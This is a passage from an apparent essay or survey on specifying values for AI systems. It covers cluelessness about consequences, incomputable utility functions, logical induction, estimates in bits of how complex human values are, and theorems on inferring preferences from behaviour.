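Lenman's main argument concerns the distant future. *The Cluelessness Objection*, an article on the website Utilitarianism.net, gives the example of a doctor who saves a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Even trivial actions can have effects on this scale, because a delay of a few seconds can change which child a couple conceives, and that child's life changes many others. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) explain how he uses these unpredictable effects to argue against consequentialism. If right acts are those with the best actual consequences, almost nobody can tell whether an important act, such as Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust, was right. But everyone can tell that Hitler acted wrongly, so consequentialism is false.

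Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, explains why the distant effects of an action don't fade or cancel out. Suppose an action has 10,000 independent effects, each as likely to add one unit of value as to remove one. The total will typically be about 80 units from zero, and with a million effects it will be about 800. A foreseen benefit of one unit is therefore almost no evidence of which action will turn out better.

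Greaves replies that people can still compare expected values. If the doctor saves the woman, her descendants could include a tyrant, but if he doesn't, other people's descendants could include one. If he has no reason to think either more likely, these possibilities cancel out, and saving the woman has the higher expected value because it preserves her life. Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The principle can give contradictory results. If we know only that a book's cover has one colour, the probability that it is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one in ten if they are red and nine other colours. Greaves thinks the doctor's case is much less problematic, because its two possibilities are symmetrical.

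The same reasoning applies to the machine in the first section that ran every program for a year. Action A led action B by 0.1, and programs with a total weight of 0.4 were still running. If nothing suggests that those programs favour B, A remains the better bet, although their results could still put B ahead.

Often there is some evidence, though. Greaves distinguishes simple cases like the doctor's from complex ones, in which people have specific reasons to expect large indirect effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. For example, saving lives in a poor country may change its population, with both good and bad results. Unfinished programs can pose the same kind of problem. Suppose the programs that took longest to finish favoured B by 0.6 on average. If half of the outstanding weight belongs to programs that will eventually finish and follow the same pattern, B will gain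 0.12 and overtake A. If only a tenth does, B will gain 0.024 and A will stay ahead. The machine has no general way to find out how much of the weight belongs to programs that will finish.

Other replies to Lenman defend different parts of consequentialism. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for consequentialists*, argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so people have reason to adopt strategies based on them. This would help to answer Lenman's point about choosing a procedure. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument to scepticism about the external world. He thinks ignorance of consequences is as poor a reason to reject consequentialism as our inability to refute the sceptic is to deny that a world exists independently of us. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum,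 also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, similarly argues that the question of what matters comes before the question of whether we can track it. These last two replies defend consequentialism as a criterion but don't help an agent choose.

### Whether incomputability is worse than ignorance

Someone could know every relevant fact and still be unable to work out what follows. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Jakob Stenseke (2024) analyses how much computation moral problems take and finds that consequentialism, rule-based ethics and virtue ethics all lead to problems that no feasible amount of computing can solve in general.

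Suppose a charity has to choose among 80 projects and can't afford them all. There are about 10^24 combinations, and a computer that checked a trillion per second would need about 38,000 years. If each project's benefit is independent of the others, fast methods can get within 1% of the best choice. If the projects affect one another in arbitrary ways, even finding a good combination may mean checking nearly all of them. Judging acts by rules instead of consequences doesn't avoid the difficulty, since no program can decide, for every set of rules written in ordinary predicate logic, whether they permit a given act.

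Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, construct an artificial version of the trolley problem in which a robot has complete information and one of its two options is clearly better. The better option depends on whether a program halts, so no algorithm can choose correctly in every such case.

An agent that must decide by Friday can't use a calculation that takes 38,000 years any more than one that never ends. So for a single decision, incomputability need not be a worse obstacle than ordinary complexity or ignorance. But incomputability is a worse obstacle for the people who write the specification. They can check a slow but computable definition on small examples, as Veness and colleagues did when they compared their agent's score with the best possible score in three-card poker. Nobody can check Oesterheld's incomputable definition this way, even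 in a tiny simulated world.

### Reasoning about a number nobody can calculate

Mathematicians regularly prove things about quantities they can't compute, and an agent can do the same. If the agent can prove from a program's text that the program is stuck in a loop, it can remove that program from the list of unfinished ones without waiting. Suppose it proves that programs with 0.32 of the outstanding 0.4 never halt. Only 0.08 remains, which is less than A's lead of 0.1, so A is certainly better, even though the agent still doesn't know the exact value of either action.

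An agent may not even need to estimate the expected values of two acts to compare them. Greaves makes this point against Fred Feldman, who had argued that the comparison requires both estimates. If A is worth R + 3 and B is worth R + 5, where R is the same incomputable quantity, B is better by 2 whatever R is. Similarly, an AI could be confident that the people inside Christiano's imagined computer would prefer a future with less pointless suffering, other things being equal, even though they might deliberate for a million years about what makes a future good.

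When proofs and direct comparisons give no answer, an agent can fall back on probabilities. If it thinks p has a 30% chance of halting, action B is worth 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46, so A, at 0.5, is the better choice. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty, because it requires an agent to give every logical truth a probability of 1. The claim that the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7 must therefore have a probability of 0 or 1, even though 10% seems reasonable.

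### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) develops a theory of probabilities for mathematical sentences. It treats an agent's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, so a price of 0.1 expresses a probability of 10%. Each day, a theorem prover adds to the list of proved sentences and the market sets new prices. Traders are fairly fast programs that buy and sell at those prices. Their possible gains and losses are calculated under every assignment of truth values that fits the proofs so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit.

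A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit. Suppose the price stayed at 0.5 for claims that some very remote digit of pi is a 7, and only a tenth of those claims were true. A trader could sell one share in each and make an average profit of 0.4 per share, so prices near 0.5 can't last. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists. Their algorithm simulates more and more traders, limits how much each can lose, and sets prices at which their combined trades make almost no profit, whichever claims are true.

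The probability that a logical inductor assigns to each sentence converges, and the final probabilities obey the laws of probability. If a fast program prints a list of theorems, their probabilities approach 1 as the list goes on, even if each proof takes far longer to find than the theorem takes to print. If the list instead contains programs that all run forever, then for any computable time limit, the inductor learns to assign a probability near 0 to the claim that the next program will halt within its limit. It can also form expectations about numbers between 0 and 1 that a formula defines but no program can compute, and in principle a utility could be such a number.

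All of this is guaranteed only in the limit. A trader can make only a finite profit in a finite number of days, so someone could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and the market would still count as a logical inductor. No program can calculate in general how long the prices will take to settle, because such a program could separate all provable sentences from all refutable ones, which is known to be impossible.

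Logical induction therefore shows that an agent can have sensible beliefs about incomputable quantities, but it doesn't show that those beliefs will be good by the time the agent needs them. An agent that makes the same sort of decision many times can learn from its mistakes, but the theorem guarantees nothing for an agent that has to decide once, on day 1,000, whether to do something irreversible. The algorithm is also much too slow to use.

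### Preferences without a computable utility function

Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, questions whether an agent needs to be able to compute its utility function in the first place. He criticises a view he calls reductive utility, in which a utility function takes a complete description of a physical world and computes its value. He prefers the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which assigns utilities to events, such as "the button gets pressed", and doesn't require the agent to describe complete worlds. The utilities have to fit together with the agent's probabilities. If E and F can't both happen, then

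$$U(E\text{ or }F)=\frac{P(E)\,U(E)+P(F)\,U(F)}{P(E)+P(F)}$$

The agent in the earlier example wants somebody to press a button at some time and doesn't care when. No program can compute this utility from the history of the world, because after any number of days without a press, somebody could still press the button the next day. In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, the agent gives "pressed at some time" a utility of 1 and "never pressed" a utility of 0. If it thinks a press has a probability of 0.9, its overall prospects are worth 0.9. If pressing the button now would raise that to 1, it should press. The agent can assign these numbers coherently without examining an infinite history.

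Demski's argument answers the objection that an incomputable utility function can't represent anyone's preferences. But coherence is a weak requirement. Each agent in the procrastination paradox could be certain that a later one will press the button, value its prospects at 1, and do nothing. These valuations satisfy the equation but are wrong if no agent ever presses the button. Likewise, an AI's estimates of the number that Christiano's process would return could all be coherent but far from the truth.

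### Confining specifications to a finite universe

Bill Hibbard argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that the infinite sets that make these definitions incomputable are an unnecessary complication in a theory of ethical AI. He cites physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that the observable universe can hold at most 10^120 bits of information. This limit grows with the square of the universe's age, so 10^124 bits should be enough for the next trillion years.

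His agents model the world with programs that have a fixed amount of memory, can make random choices, and use only loops whose length is set in advance, so they always halt. An agent's best model of its history h is the program q that maximises P(h | q) × 2^-|q|, where |q| is the length of q in bits. The search for q is finite because one candidate lists the agent's observations in order. If that program is 1,000 bits long, it scores 2^-1000, and any longer program scores less.

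Finite sets also avoid some of the problems of infinite ones. A utility function on finitely many histories always has a maximum, so expected utilities can't diverge. A program could in principle check whether any statement about a finite domain is true by going through the cases. Hibbard argues that this avoids the difficulties Gödel's theorems create for agents that try to prove their successors trustworthy.

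Searching all programs of up to 1,000 bits would take an enormous amount of computing time, because there are about 10^301 of them. Hibbard admits that the search is impractical and that an agent inside a finite universe couldn't carry out his equations. Limiting memory makes the halting problem solvable in principle, but this helps the agent little. A deterministic machine with n bits of memory must halt or repeat a state within 2^n steps, so running it for that long reveals whether it ever halts. With 10^124 bits, that could take up to 2^(10^124) steps. Very large utilities also remain a problem, because numbers of 10^124 bits are large enough for promises like the one in Pascal's mugging.

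Using only the most probable program as its model can also lead the agent to ignore a likely disaster. For example, that program might have a 40% chance of being right, while two others with 30% each predict that an action will be disastrous. Hibbard also considers mixing all the programs, which brings back an infinite sum, but a computer could approximate this sum to any accuracy.

The finite limit is also an assumption about the world. Lloyd's figure covers only the observable universe. A specification confined to 10^124 bits cannot describe anything larger, so it loses the generality Kosoy sought by defining utility over every possible universe. If physicists later found that the limit was wrong, an agent with the limit built into its prior could not learn this from any evidence, and its utility function might not cover the world it was in. Hibbard replies that designers could choose a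 much larger limit, as long as it is finite. A very small limit could also be useful, because designers could then exactly calculate a definition like Oesterheld's in a world of a few cells and see whether empty space outweighs everything else.

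## Whether human values are complex: thought experiments and estimates in bits

Hibbard's limit of 10^124 bits is large enough for almost any definition of the good, but someone still has to write the definition, and how long it must be depends on what people care about. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, thought that only pleasure is valuable in itself, and a definition of pleasure might fit on a page. If he was wrong, designers need either a very long definition or an indirect one that specifies where an agent can find human values.

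### Complexity and fragility

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the best-known case against short definitions of human values in *Complexity of value*, an online encyclopedia entry. Suppose programmers have to finish an AI that will get no further information from humans, either by observing them or asking for advice. According to the complexity-of-value thesis, this AI will do the right thing only if its utility function contains a large amount of data.

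An AI that can observe people could start with a short program and learn the rest from them, so the thesis covers only direct definitions of the good. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, the full version of the entry, also restricts the thesis to methods designers could use in practice. Yudkowsky's example of an impractical method is a Turing machine, a very simple kind of computer, with 100 states and a table of rules that takes less than 1,800 bits. In principle, such a machine might pick out human values by running histories of evolution until one produced a species similar to ours. Yudkowsky doesn't count this as a refutation because it would take an unrealistic amount of computing power, and the machine would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species in the process.

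LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, a separate article with the same title, makes no such exception. It defines the thesis as the claim that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity. If the 100-state machine exists, the complexity of human values is under 1,800 bits plus the length of a short interpreter, so the LessWrong version is false, but Yudkowsky's may still be true.

The fragility-of-value thesis concerns mistakes in a definition of human values. LessWrong's article compares them to a wrong digit in a phone number, since dialling nine digits out of ten correctly doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. An AI that had learned every human value except novelty might fill the future with people who replay a single best experience forever. Yudkowsky imagines a complete definition of worthwhile happiness that takes 1,000 bytes. An AI with 950 of them might produce none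 of the value, for instance if the missing 50 contained the requirement that somebody be conscious.

Values can be fragile or complex without being both. A random ten-digit phone number contains only 33 bits, but one wrong digit makes it useless. For complexity without fragility, suppose a million unrelated things are good, each can add up to one unit of value, and there are enough resources for all of them. A definition that leaves out ten thousand of them is still very long, but an agent that follows it loses at most 1% of the value. If the goods multiply instead of adding up, leaving out even one can destroy all the value, because the agent may let that good fall to zero. The novelty example suggests that some human goods do multiply, though someone might think an endless replay of the best experience is still worth a great deal. Formal models of fragility depend on assumptions of this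 kind.

### Drives, wishes and missing conditions

One reason to expect human values to be complex is how they evolved. According to LessWrong's article, natural selection gave our ancestors psychological drives that keep working whether or not they still help anyone reproduce. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the example of an animal that spits out a bitter berry. Its sense of taste steers it away from poison in advance, whereas natural selection would otherwise have acted by killing the animals that ate it. The animal can dislike the taste without any concept of survival. Human drives for food, sex, friendship and status solved different problems, and there is no obvious reason why one rule should produce them all.

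Short wishes also leave out conditions that nobody thinks to state. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and forgot that he also wanted to eat and hug his family. Heylighen recalls that Yudkowsky raised this problem against Hibbard's early proposal for an AI that would maximise human happiness. If the AI measured happiness by counting smiles, it could fill the universe with microscopic smiling faces.

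Yudkowsky extends the example into a conversation between programmers and an AI. The programmers ask for worthwhile happiness, and the AI offers a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After they explain further, it offers a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a human in a simulated world. The programmers answer that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each of the programmers' answers depends on a preference that their earlier answers didn't imply.

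The philosopher William Frankena listed things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. Yudkowsky argues that treating freedom as a means to happiness, and so shortening the list, works only for weak agents. In his view, an agent that can change the world only slightly may give people more freedom to make them happier, but a powerful one would produce more happiness by building brains and setting them to maximum happiness.

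These examples count against particular short definitions. Yudkowsky concedes that no single demonstration covers all other short definitions, and adds an argument from the rarity of compressible strings. He says fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes could be compressed to 990 bytes. This greatly understates his case, because ten bytes are 80 bits and the true share is below one in 10^23. But the argument depends on every string being equally likely. Human values came from physical laws and natural selection, and a process with short rules can produce things that look complicated but have short descriptions, like the digits of pi.

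Yudkowsky also contrasts values with knowledge. Evolution selected people for finding fruit and avoiding snakes, but they later discovered general relativity. He attributes this to a few principles that work for all factual questions, such as preferring simple hypotheses and updating on evidence. If values have no similar core of principles, an AI that handles many moral problems correctly may still fail on an unfamiliar one.

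### Evidence from psychology

Experiments show that people often don't know why they make the choices they do. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes one in which researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The researchers then secretly handed each man the photograph he had not chosen and asked him to explain his choice. Very few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained a choice they had not made. Some said they liked the woman's smile, although the woman they had chosen looked solemn.

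Moral judgements also respond to things people would consider irrelevant. Muehlhauser and Helm cite studies in which these judgements shifted with the smell of fresh bread, an unpleasant smell too faint to notice, or a feeling of cleanliness. The brain also seems to have more than one way of assigning value. Habits favour actions that were rewarded before, while goal-directed choices rely on an idea of the desired result. The value a person assigns to an object can depend on whether they are looking at it or think they own it.

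Muehlhauser and Helm add that neuroscientists have found neurons whose firing rates encode the expected value of an action. Other neuroscientists think many such experiments can be explained by animals learning what to do without calculating values. Walasek and Brown (2023) deny that everyday choice relies on any universal scale of value. In their view, people compare options by narrower standards that depend on their goals, motivations or current state. A utility function for such a person would have to specify when each standard applies, or contradict some of her choices.

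Most of this evidence shows that values are hard to discover, which is different from having high Kolmogorov complexity. A forgotten four-digit PIN is hard to discover but contains only about 13 bits. Few people would want the smell of bread to influence an AI's moral judgements, so a description of their values could leave that influence out. Muehlhauser and Helm themselves write that if people could revise their desires to fit their preferences about what to want, the resulting values "might be simpler and easier to specify."

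### Theories with one basic value

To test moral theories, Muehlhauser and Helm imagine an all-powerful genie that will return in fifty years and enforce whatever principles you give it, literally and forever. If you tell it to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, all repeating the same intensely pleasant experience. If you tell it to minimise human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If you tell it to satisfy human desires, it may rewire people to want only to lie on the ground, because that is easier than building a world that satisfies their conflicting desires.

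A convinced hedonist can accept the first result. The main evidence against it is that people find it horrible, and Muehlhauser and Helm's examples give reasons to distrust such reactions. But these reactions are better evidence about what humans value than about what is truly good. If almost everyone still rejected the genie's universe after careful thought, "maximise pleasure" would be a poor description of human values even if hedonism were the correct moral theory.

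Desire theories also have one basic principle, but they don't make values simple. "Give people what they would want if they were fully informed" is a short instruction only because it refers to people, whose minds contain all the detail. LessWrong's article allows that ethics could also be short if only some of the things people value matter morally and those things follow manageable rules.

### Whether reflection would simplify values

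Wei Dai doubted the evolutionary argument that human values are complex. In *What's wrong with simplicity of value*, he supposes that a person's actual values are those she would endorse in reflective equilibrium, when her principles and judgements fit together after enough thought. Her evolved drives are complex, but she might decide that most of them are merely behaviour rather than values.

One reader asked whether Dai would give up boredom, or sympathy for other people. Dai thought he might. When he asked himself why people shouldn't enjoy the same thing over and over, he found that he disliked things that look too easy. The only reason he could find for this dislike was a wish to seem like someone who enjoys a challenge, and he didn't want to base his values on that. He argued that a person needs a reason to turn an intuition into a preference, but not to leave it out.

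The reader answered that the result would then depend on where someone starts. He would begin by protecting his values against simplification, Dai would begin by relaxing that protection, and they could end up with very different values. Dai agreed that reflection could lead people to different values. If so, the complexity thesis may be true of only some people.

Another participant compared simple values to air molecules that happen to form a regular grid in one corner of a room. Brains contain an enormous amount of detail, and he thought it would take strong evidence to show that it all amounts to a simple rule. Dai pointed out that some of this detail clearly doesn't matter, such as a Tourette patient's tendency to curse at random. Someone else asked why simplicity should be rare, since mathematics is full of simple things.

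A third participant argued that even utilitarianism leaves many questions open, such as whether two identical minds count twice, whether storing a larger number in a computer's memory makes its pleasure more valuable, whether an agent should maximise total or average welfare, and what it should do in an infinite universe. Dai replied that such questions might show that designers are unlikely to get values right by writing them down, but not that human values are much more complex than those of a pleasure maximiser. Counting bits supports him, since the answers to a hundred yes-or-no questions take only 100 bits, although someone who guessed would have less than one chance in 10^30 of getting them all right.

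The same participant expected some complex values to survive reflection because holding them gives a person a reason to keep them. For example, a person who wants varied experiences has a reason not to become someone content with a single one. A commenter objected that a false belief can also lead its holder to keep it, and that this is a poor reason for keeping it.

Dai thought the question mattered in practice because, if the right values are simple, researchers might find them within a few decades and program them directly into an AI. Critics answered that designers' uncertainty about values would be complicated in the meantime, and that sixty years of work on utilitarianism had not produced a theory precise enough to program. Dai replied that until recently utilitarians had little reason to be so precise. He shows that complex drives don't prove complex values, but he doesn't offer a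 simple definition of values that people would endorse.

A commenter in another LessWrong discussion warned against inferring the complexity of values from the complexity of outcomes. An agent that wants only to win at Go may develop elaborate strategies. Elaborate things can still have low Kolmogorov complexity, however. If an agent with utility function u chooses the best outcome x from a finite set S, then

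$$K(x)\le K(S)+K(u)+c$$

because a short program can go through S in order and print the first outcome with the highest score. Real agents also have to work with whatever surrounds them, so the history of a galactic civilisation would include a great deal of information about the positions of stars. An observer who measured that history in bits would learn little about how complex the civilisation's values were.

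### Making complexity the goal

Designers could avoid listing human values by choosing a mathematical quantity and treating it as the good. Schmidhuber tried to explain human values as a drive for compression progress, which rewards an agent for finding shorter descriptions of what it has observed. This may explain part of the appeal of science and music, but Arbital's entry lists it among the failed attempts to reduce all values to one. Suppose a machine shows an agent a million bits that look random, then reveals that a short program produced them from a 128-bit key. The agent's description of them shrinks from a million bits to a few thousand at most, which would earn it a huge reward for learning something nobody cares about.

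In the discussion of *Complexity based moral values*, a LessWrong post by Dmytry, one participant thought a life spent breaking codes would be respectable even though the codes were nonsense. A critic of the post replied that people value complex things, but that the complexity results from what they value and is not something to pursue for its own sake.

Random strings have the highest Kolmogorov complexity, so maximising it would fill the world with noise. In their 2019 book chapter *Universal Ethics*, Vidal and Delahaye prefer logical depth, which the physicist Charles Bennett introduced in 1988. A string's logical depth is the time its shortest program takes to print it. A million zeros have little depth because a short loop prints them quickly, and a random string has little because its shortest program just copies it out. The first million digits of pi have more because their short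 program has to do a long calculation. Vidal and Delahaye call this property organised complexity and attribute it to living things, works of art and scientific theories. They want agents to preserve it, increase it, and support whatever does either.

Vidal and Delahaye's proposal explains why people care more about the last copy of a book than about one copy among a hundred, and why they protect endangered species. But it doesn't specify how to add up depth. If two libraries have identical collections with a depth of 100, their total depth is about 100 when measured together and 200 when measured separately. The first method rewards new works, while the second also rewards copies. Vidal and Delahaye also consider raising the lowest depth, the highest depth, or the product of all depths, but they do not choose among these options.

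Applied strictly, the measure would also make a genius more valuable than an average person. Vidal and Delahaye avoid this by giving all humans equal rights, because the alternative would cause social and political difficulties. This correction is sensible, but it doesn't follow from logical depth.

They mention Bitcoin's blockchain, a public record that takes vast amounts of computation to produce, as a practical link between depth and value. Zenil (2018), in *A Review and Introduction to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches*, considers the blockchain a waste of electricity that increases depth without any evident benefit. He also objects that the theory gives little guidance on whether to donate to charity, torture an animal or kill a neighbour, since any of these might increase or reduce depth. If machines could someday produce depth more efficiently than people, people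 would become irrelevant to the theory.

Logical depth is also incomputable. Vidal and Delahaye hope that approximations will be good enough, as they often are for Kolmogorov complexity. But estimates of Kolmogorov complexity can only fall, while an estimate of depth can rise or fall sharply when somebody finds a shorter program. For example, a file that looks random seems to have almost no depth, so an agent that valued depth might delete it. If someone then discovered a short program that takes a year to print the file, its estimated depth would rise from a moment to a year.

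### The genome and the brain

The human genome gives a rough upper limit on the complexity of the inborn part of human values. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each takes 2 bits because there are four possible kinds. That makes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes, before compression.

Much of the genome's 775 megabytes has nothing to do with values. The genome also affects livers and skin, and it contains long repetitive stretches that compress well. Only 1 to 2% of it, or about 8 to 16 megabytes, codes for proteins. But a genome needs a cell to read it, much as a program needs a computer, and the 775 megabytes don't include a description of cells or the chemistry they depend on. The figure is therefore an upper limit on the complexity of inborn values only if that description is already given.

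They don't include culture either. Human genes have changed very little in the past three centuries, while many societies that accepted slavery have come to condemn it. The information behind that change is in laws, books, conversations and memories. A thousand books of 500 kilobytes each would take 500 megabytes before compression, nearly two-thirds as much as the genome.

A brain reflects both genes and culture. It has about 86 billion neurons and perhaps 100 trillion connections. Identifying the neuron at the far end of a connection takes about 36 bits, and the connection's strength might take another 5. The whole wiring diagram then takes about 4 × 10^15 bits, or 500 terabytes, more than 600,000 times as much as the genome. The genome is far too small to specify each connection, so most of the detail must come from general rules of growth, from experience and from chance. Much of the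 wiring presumably serves memory, vision and movement, so 500 terabytes is a very generous upper limit on the complexity of one person's values.

None of these figures shows that values are complex, because each is an upper limit and the true number could be smaller. A lower limit would be much harder to establish because, by Chaitin's theorem, no mathematical theory can prove lower limits beyond a certain size. The case for complexity therefore has to rely on the repeated failure of short definitions and on what scientists know about the origin of values.

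### Compressing moral judgements

Moral judgements can also provide evidence, because a short rule that predicts them would compress them. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, people around the world chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In Zenil's summary, people in Eastern countries gave more weight to sparing the elderly and pedestrians obeying the law. People in Western countries gave more weight to sparing the young and the greatest number of people, and those in Southern countries to sparing women, the young and people of high status.

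These comparisons measure differences between populations, not numbers of bits, but someone could use the same kind of data to measure compression. Suppose there are a million judgements between two options, and recording them directly takes a million bits. A model with 20 weights of 10 bits each predicts 80% of them correctly. Recording its errors takes about 0.72 bits per judgement, so the total is about 722,000 bits including the weights. A larger model with 10,000 weights takes 100,000 bits and predicts 85% correctly. Recording its errors takes about 0.61 bits per judgement, for a total of about 710,000 bits. The larger model gives a slightly shorter description here, but with only 100,000 judgements its description would be much longer, at about 161,000 bits against 72,000.

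The remaining bits could reflect carelessness, disagreement between people, or values that the model leaves out. Good compression wouldn't prove that values are simple either, because the experimenters had already labelled each figure as a child, an elderly person or a dog, and a model of the answers doesn't have to define those concepts.

Heylighen gives the example of a shopper who compares products by 24 criteria, such as safety and elegance. If each criterion's weight takes 10 bits and the interaction between each of the 276 pairs of criteria takes another 10, the total is 3,000 bits. Defining safety and elegance would probably take far more. Heylighen thinks real decisions involve so many interacting variables that nobody could write down a complete utility function.

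### Describing values and locating them

All of these estimates concern descriptions of what people value. A specification can instead say where to find people and how to work out what they value, which gives another upper limit:

$$K(\text{values})\le K(\text{physics})+K(\text{place})+K(\text{procedure})+c$$

Here "physics" means the laws and initial state of the universe, "place" picks out humanity within it, and "procedure" is a program that extrapolates values from the people it finds there. If physics takes 2,000 bits, humanity's place in space and time takes 500, and the procedure takes 100,000, the total is 102,500 bits. That is less than 13 kilobytes, or about a sixty-thousandth the size of the genome. Friendship and beauty aren't in the specification, so a computer would have to simulate the universe, find the people and work out that they care about such things.

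The true total could be much larger. If physical events involve real chance, the laws alone don't determine our history, and recording every chance event would take an enormous number of bits. A program could avoid recording most of them by searching for a distinctive file, as Leake's does, but it might then find an imitation in another universe. The choice of universal machine also matters at this scale, because an interpreter of 50,000 bits, like the one in the earlier example of LISP and Python, would increase the total by almost half.

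A short specification of this kind could still be useless to an agent. If the simulation took 10^120 steps, no computer could finish it, yet those steps would add only about 400 bits to its Levin complexity, which is a program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. Yudkowsky requires that a method be usable in practice, which excludes such a program, so his version of the thesis could be true even if human values have low Kolmogorov complexity.

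An agent that can already examine human brains needs only the procedure, not a simulation of the universe, so K(values | human brains) is at most about 100,000 bits in this example, however large K(values) may be. A random 1,000-bit password takes about 1,000 bits to describe, but someone who has the notebook it's written in needs only a page and line number, perhaps 20 bits. Human writing could shorten the description of values in the same way, which bears on the researcher Matthew Barnett's argument from language models.

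A short procedure may exist without anyone knowing what it is. Arbital's entry says that nobody has a simple rule that turns observations of humans into their true values. Someone with a perfect scan of every brain would still have to decide, as Dai did with boredom, which drives to treat as values and which as mere behaviour. The data may also leave some details unsettled. Suppose people's judgements determine 950 bytes of Yudkowsky's 1,000-byte definition and provide no evidence about the other 50. Then 2^400 definitions fit the data equally well, and if values are fragile, an agent that picked one at random would probably lose most of what people care about.

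## Theorems on inferring values and on the cost of errors

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) shows that simplicity does not reliably separate what people want from the mistakes they make. When many definitions of human values fit the same data, an agent could choose the simplest, much as the Solomonoff prior gives simpler explanations more weight, and still count people's mistakes among their values.

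### Planners and rewards

Mindermann and Armstrong model a person as a pair of functions, a planner p and a reward function R. The reward function assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy π, and every pair with p(R) = π fits it perfectly.

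Suppose a woman has soup for lunch when she could have had salad, and stays up late when she could have gone to bed. At least four accounts fit her behaviour:

| Planner | Soup | Salad | Late night | Early night | A helpful AI would arrange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Soup and a late night |
| Perfectly anti-rational | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Salad and an early night |
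| Ignores reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Anything |
| Sensible about food, weak-willed about bedtime | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Soup and an early night |

The accounts make the same predictions about everything she will ever do, so watching her for longer won't show which is right. Mindermann and Armstrong already assume that the observer knows her whole policy. Every reward function fits, because some planner turns it into her behaviour. An AI that doesn't know which reward function is right also can't choose a policy that avoids a large shortfall under all of them. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that, whatever the AI does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest shortfall possible.

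A simplicity prior would weight each pair by 2^-K(p, R). Let c be the number of bits that a programming language needs for simple conversions, such as applying a planner to a reward function. Anyone who has a pair that fits can compute the policy from it, so

$$K(\pi)\le K(p,R)+c$$

Short programs can also compute the rational, anti-rational and reward-ignoring accounts from the policy. The rational one, for example, gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. Each therefore takes at most K(π) + c bits, which is within 2c bits of the simplest pair. If the policy takes a million bits and c is 100, every pair that fits takes at least 999,900 bits, and these three take at most 1,000,100. The weak-willed account must also specify which of her choices are mistakes. If that takes 5,000 bits beyond the policy, the account gets at most 2^-4,900 of the weight of any of the other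 three.

Mindermann and Armstrong only conjecture that the sensible account needs many extra bits, and they offer evidence from psychology. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account would have to give the size of this bias for each kind of good. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument, so an account of someone's mistakes contains information about whoever wrote it.

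A related result needs no conjecture. If we reverse the sign of the reward function and use a planner that treats the reversed rewards as the old planner treated the originals, the new pair predicts the same behaviour and has about the same complexity. For example, the weak-willed account has a counterpart in which the woman wants salad and a late night, and chooses against her wishes at lunch and in line with them at bedtime. A small difference in complexity can still mean a large difference in weight, since 20 bits amount to odds of a million to one. But the programming language determines which account gets more weight, and observing the woman's behaviour can't change the odds.

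The whole argument depends on the choice of language. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that the sensible account would be the simplest in a language where the one-symbol program "0" stands for it. They exclude such languages by requiring that the conversions be short, which seems fair for languages people actually use.

Others have suggested changing the measure of complexity, and an appendix to the preprint version, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), answers several of their suggestions. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because the planner that ignores reward runs as fast as the policy. Limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the fully rational account, and limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the account with no rewards. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally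 complex excludes both accounts, but still allows one in which the woman is rational in half of all situations and indifferent to reward in the rest.

### What structure and charity add

The theorem is about behaviour, while Ku and Oesterheld also use the physical structure that produces it. In the preprint's example, Alice has a full house at poker and calls Bob's bet, which he can win only if he holds four tens. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that four tens are unlikely. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he has them. Someone who could read the algorithm in her head could tell whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but they would first need to know that the part of her brain they had labelled "cards" stood for cards.

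Ku's rule for tying concepts to sense data addresses this, and her causal test should exclude the reward-ignoring planner for anyone who compares options before choosing. Charity counts against the anti-rational planner. Mindermann and Armstrong call requirements like these normative assumptions. Observation can't supply them, and no method can find a sensible reward function without them. Their theorem therefore explains why Ku needs more than compression, but it doesn't refute her specification.

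It does make the balance between Ku's requirements important. If the program is too charitable, it will conclude that the woman wants her late nights, and if it isn't charitable enough, the anti-rational account returns. The woman's higher-order preferences may help, since she may want to be someone who goes to bed on time, but Ku still has to decide how much weight to give charity relative to compression.

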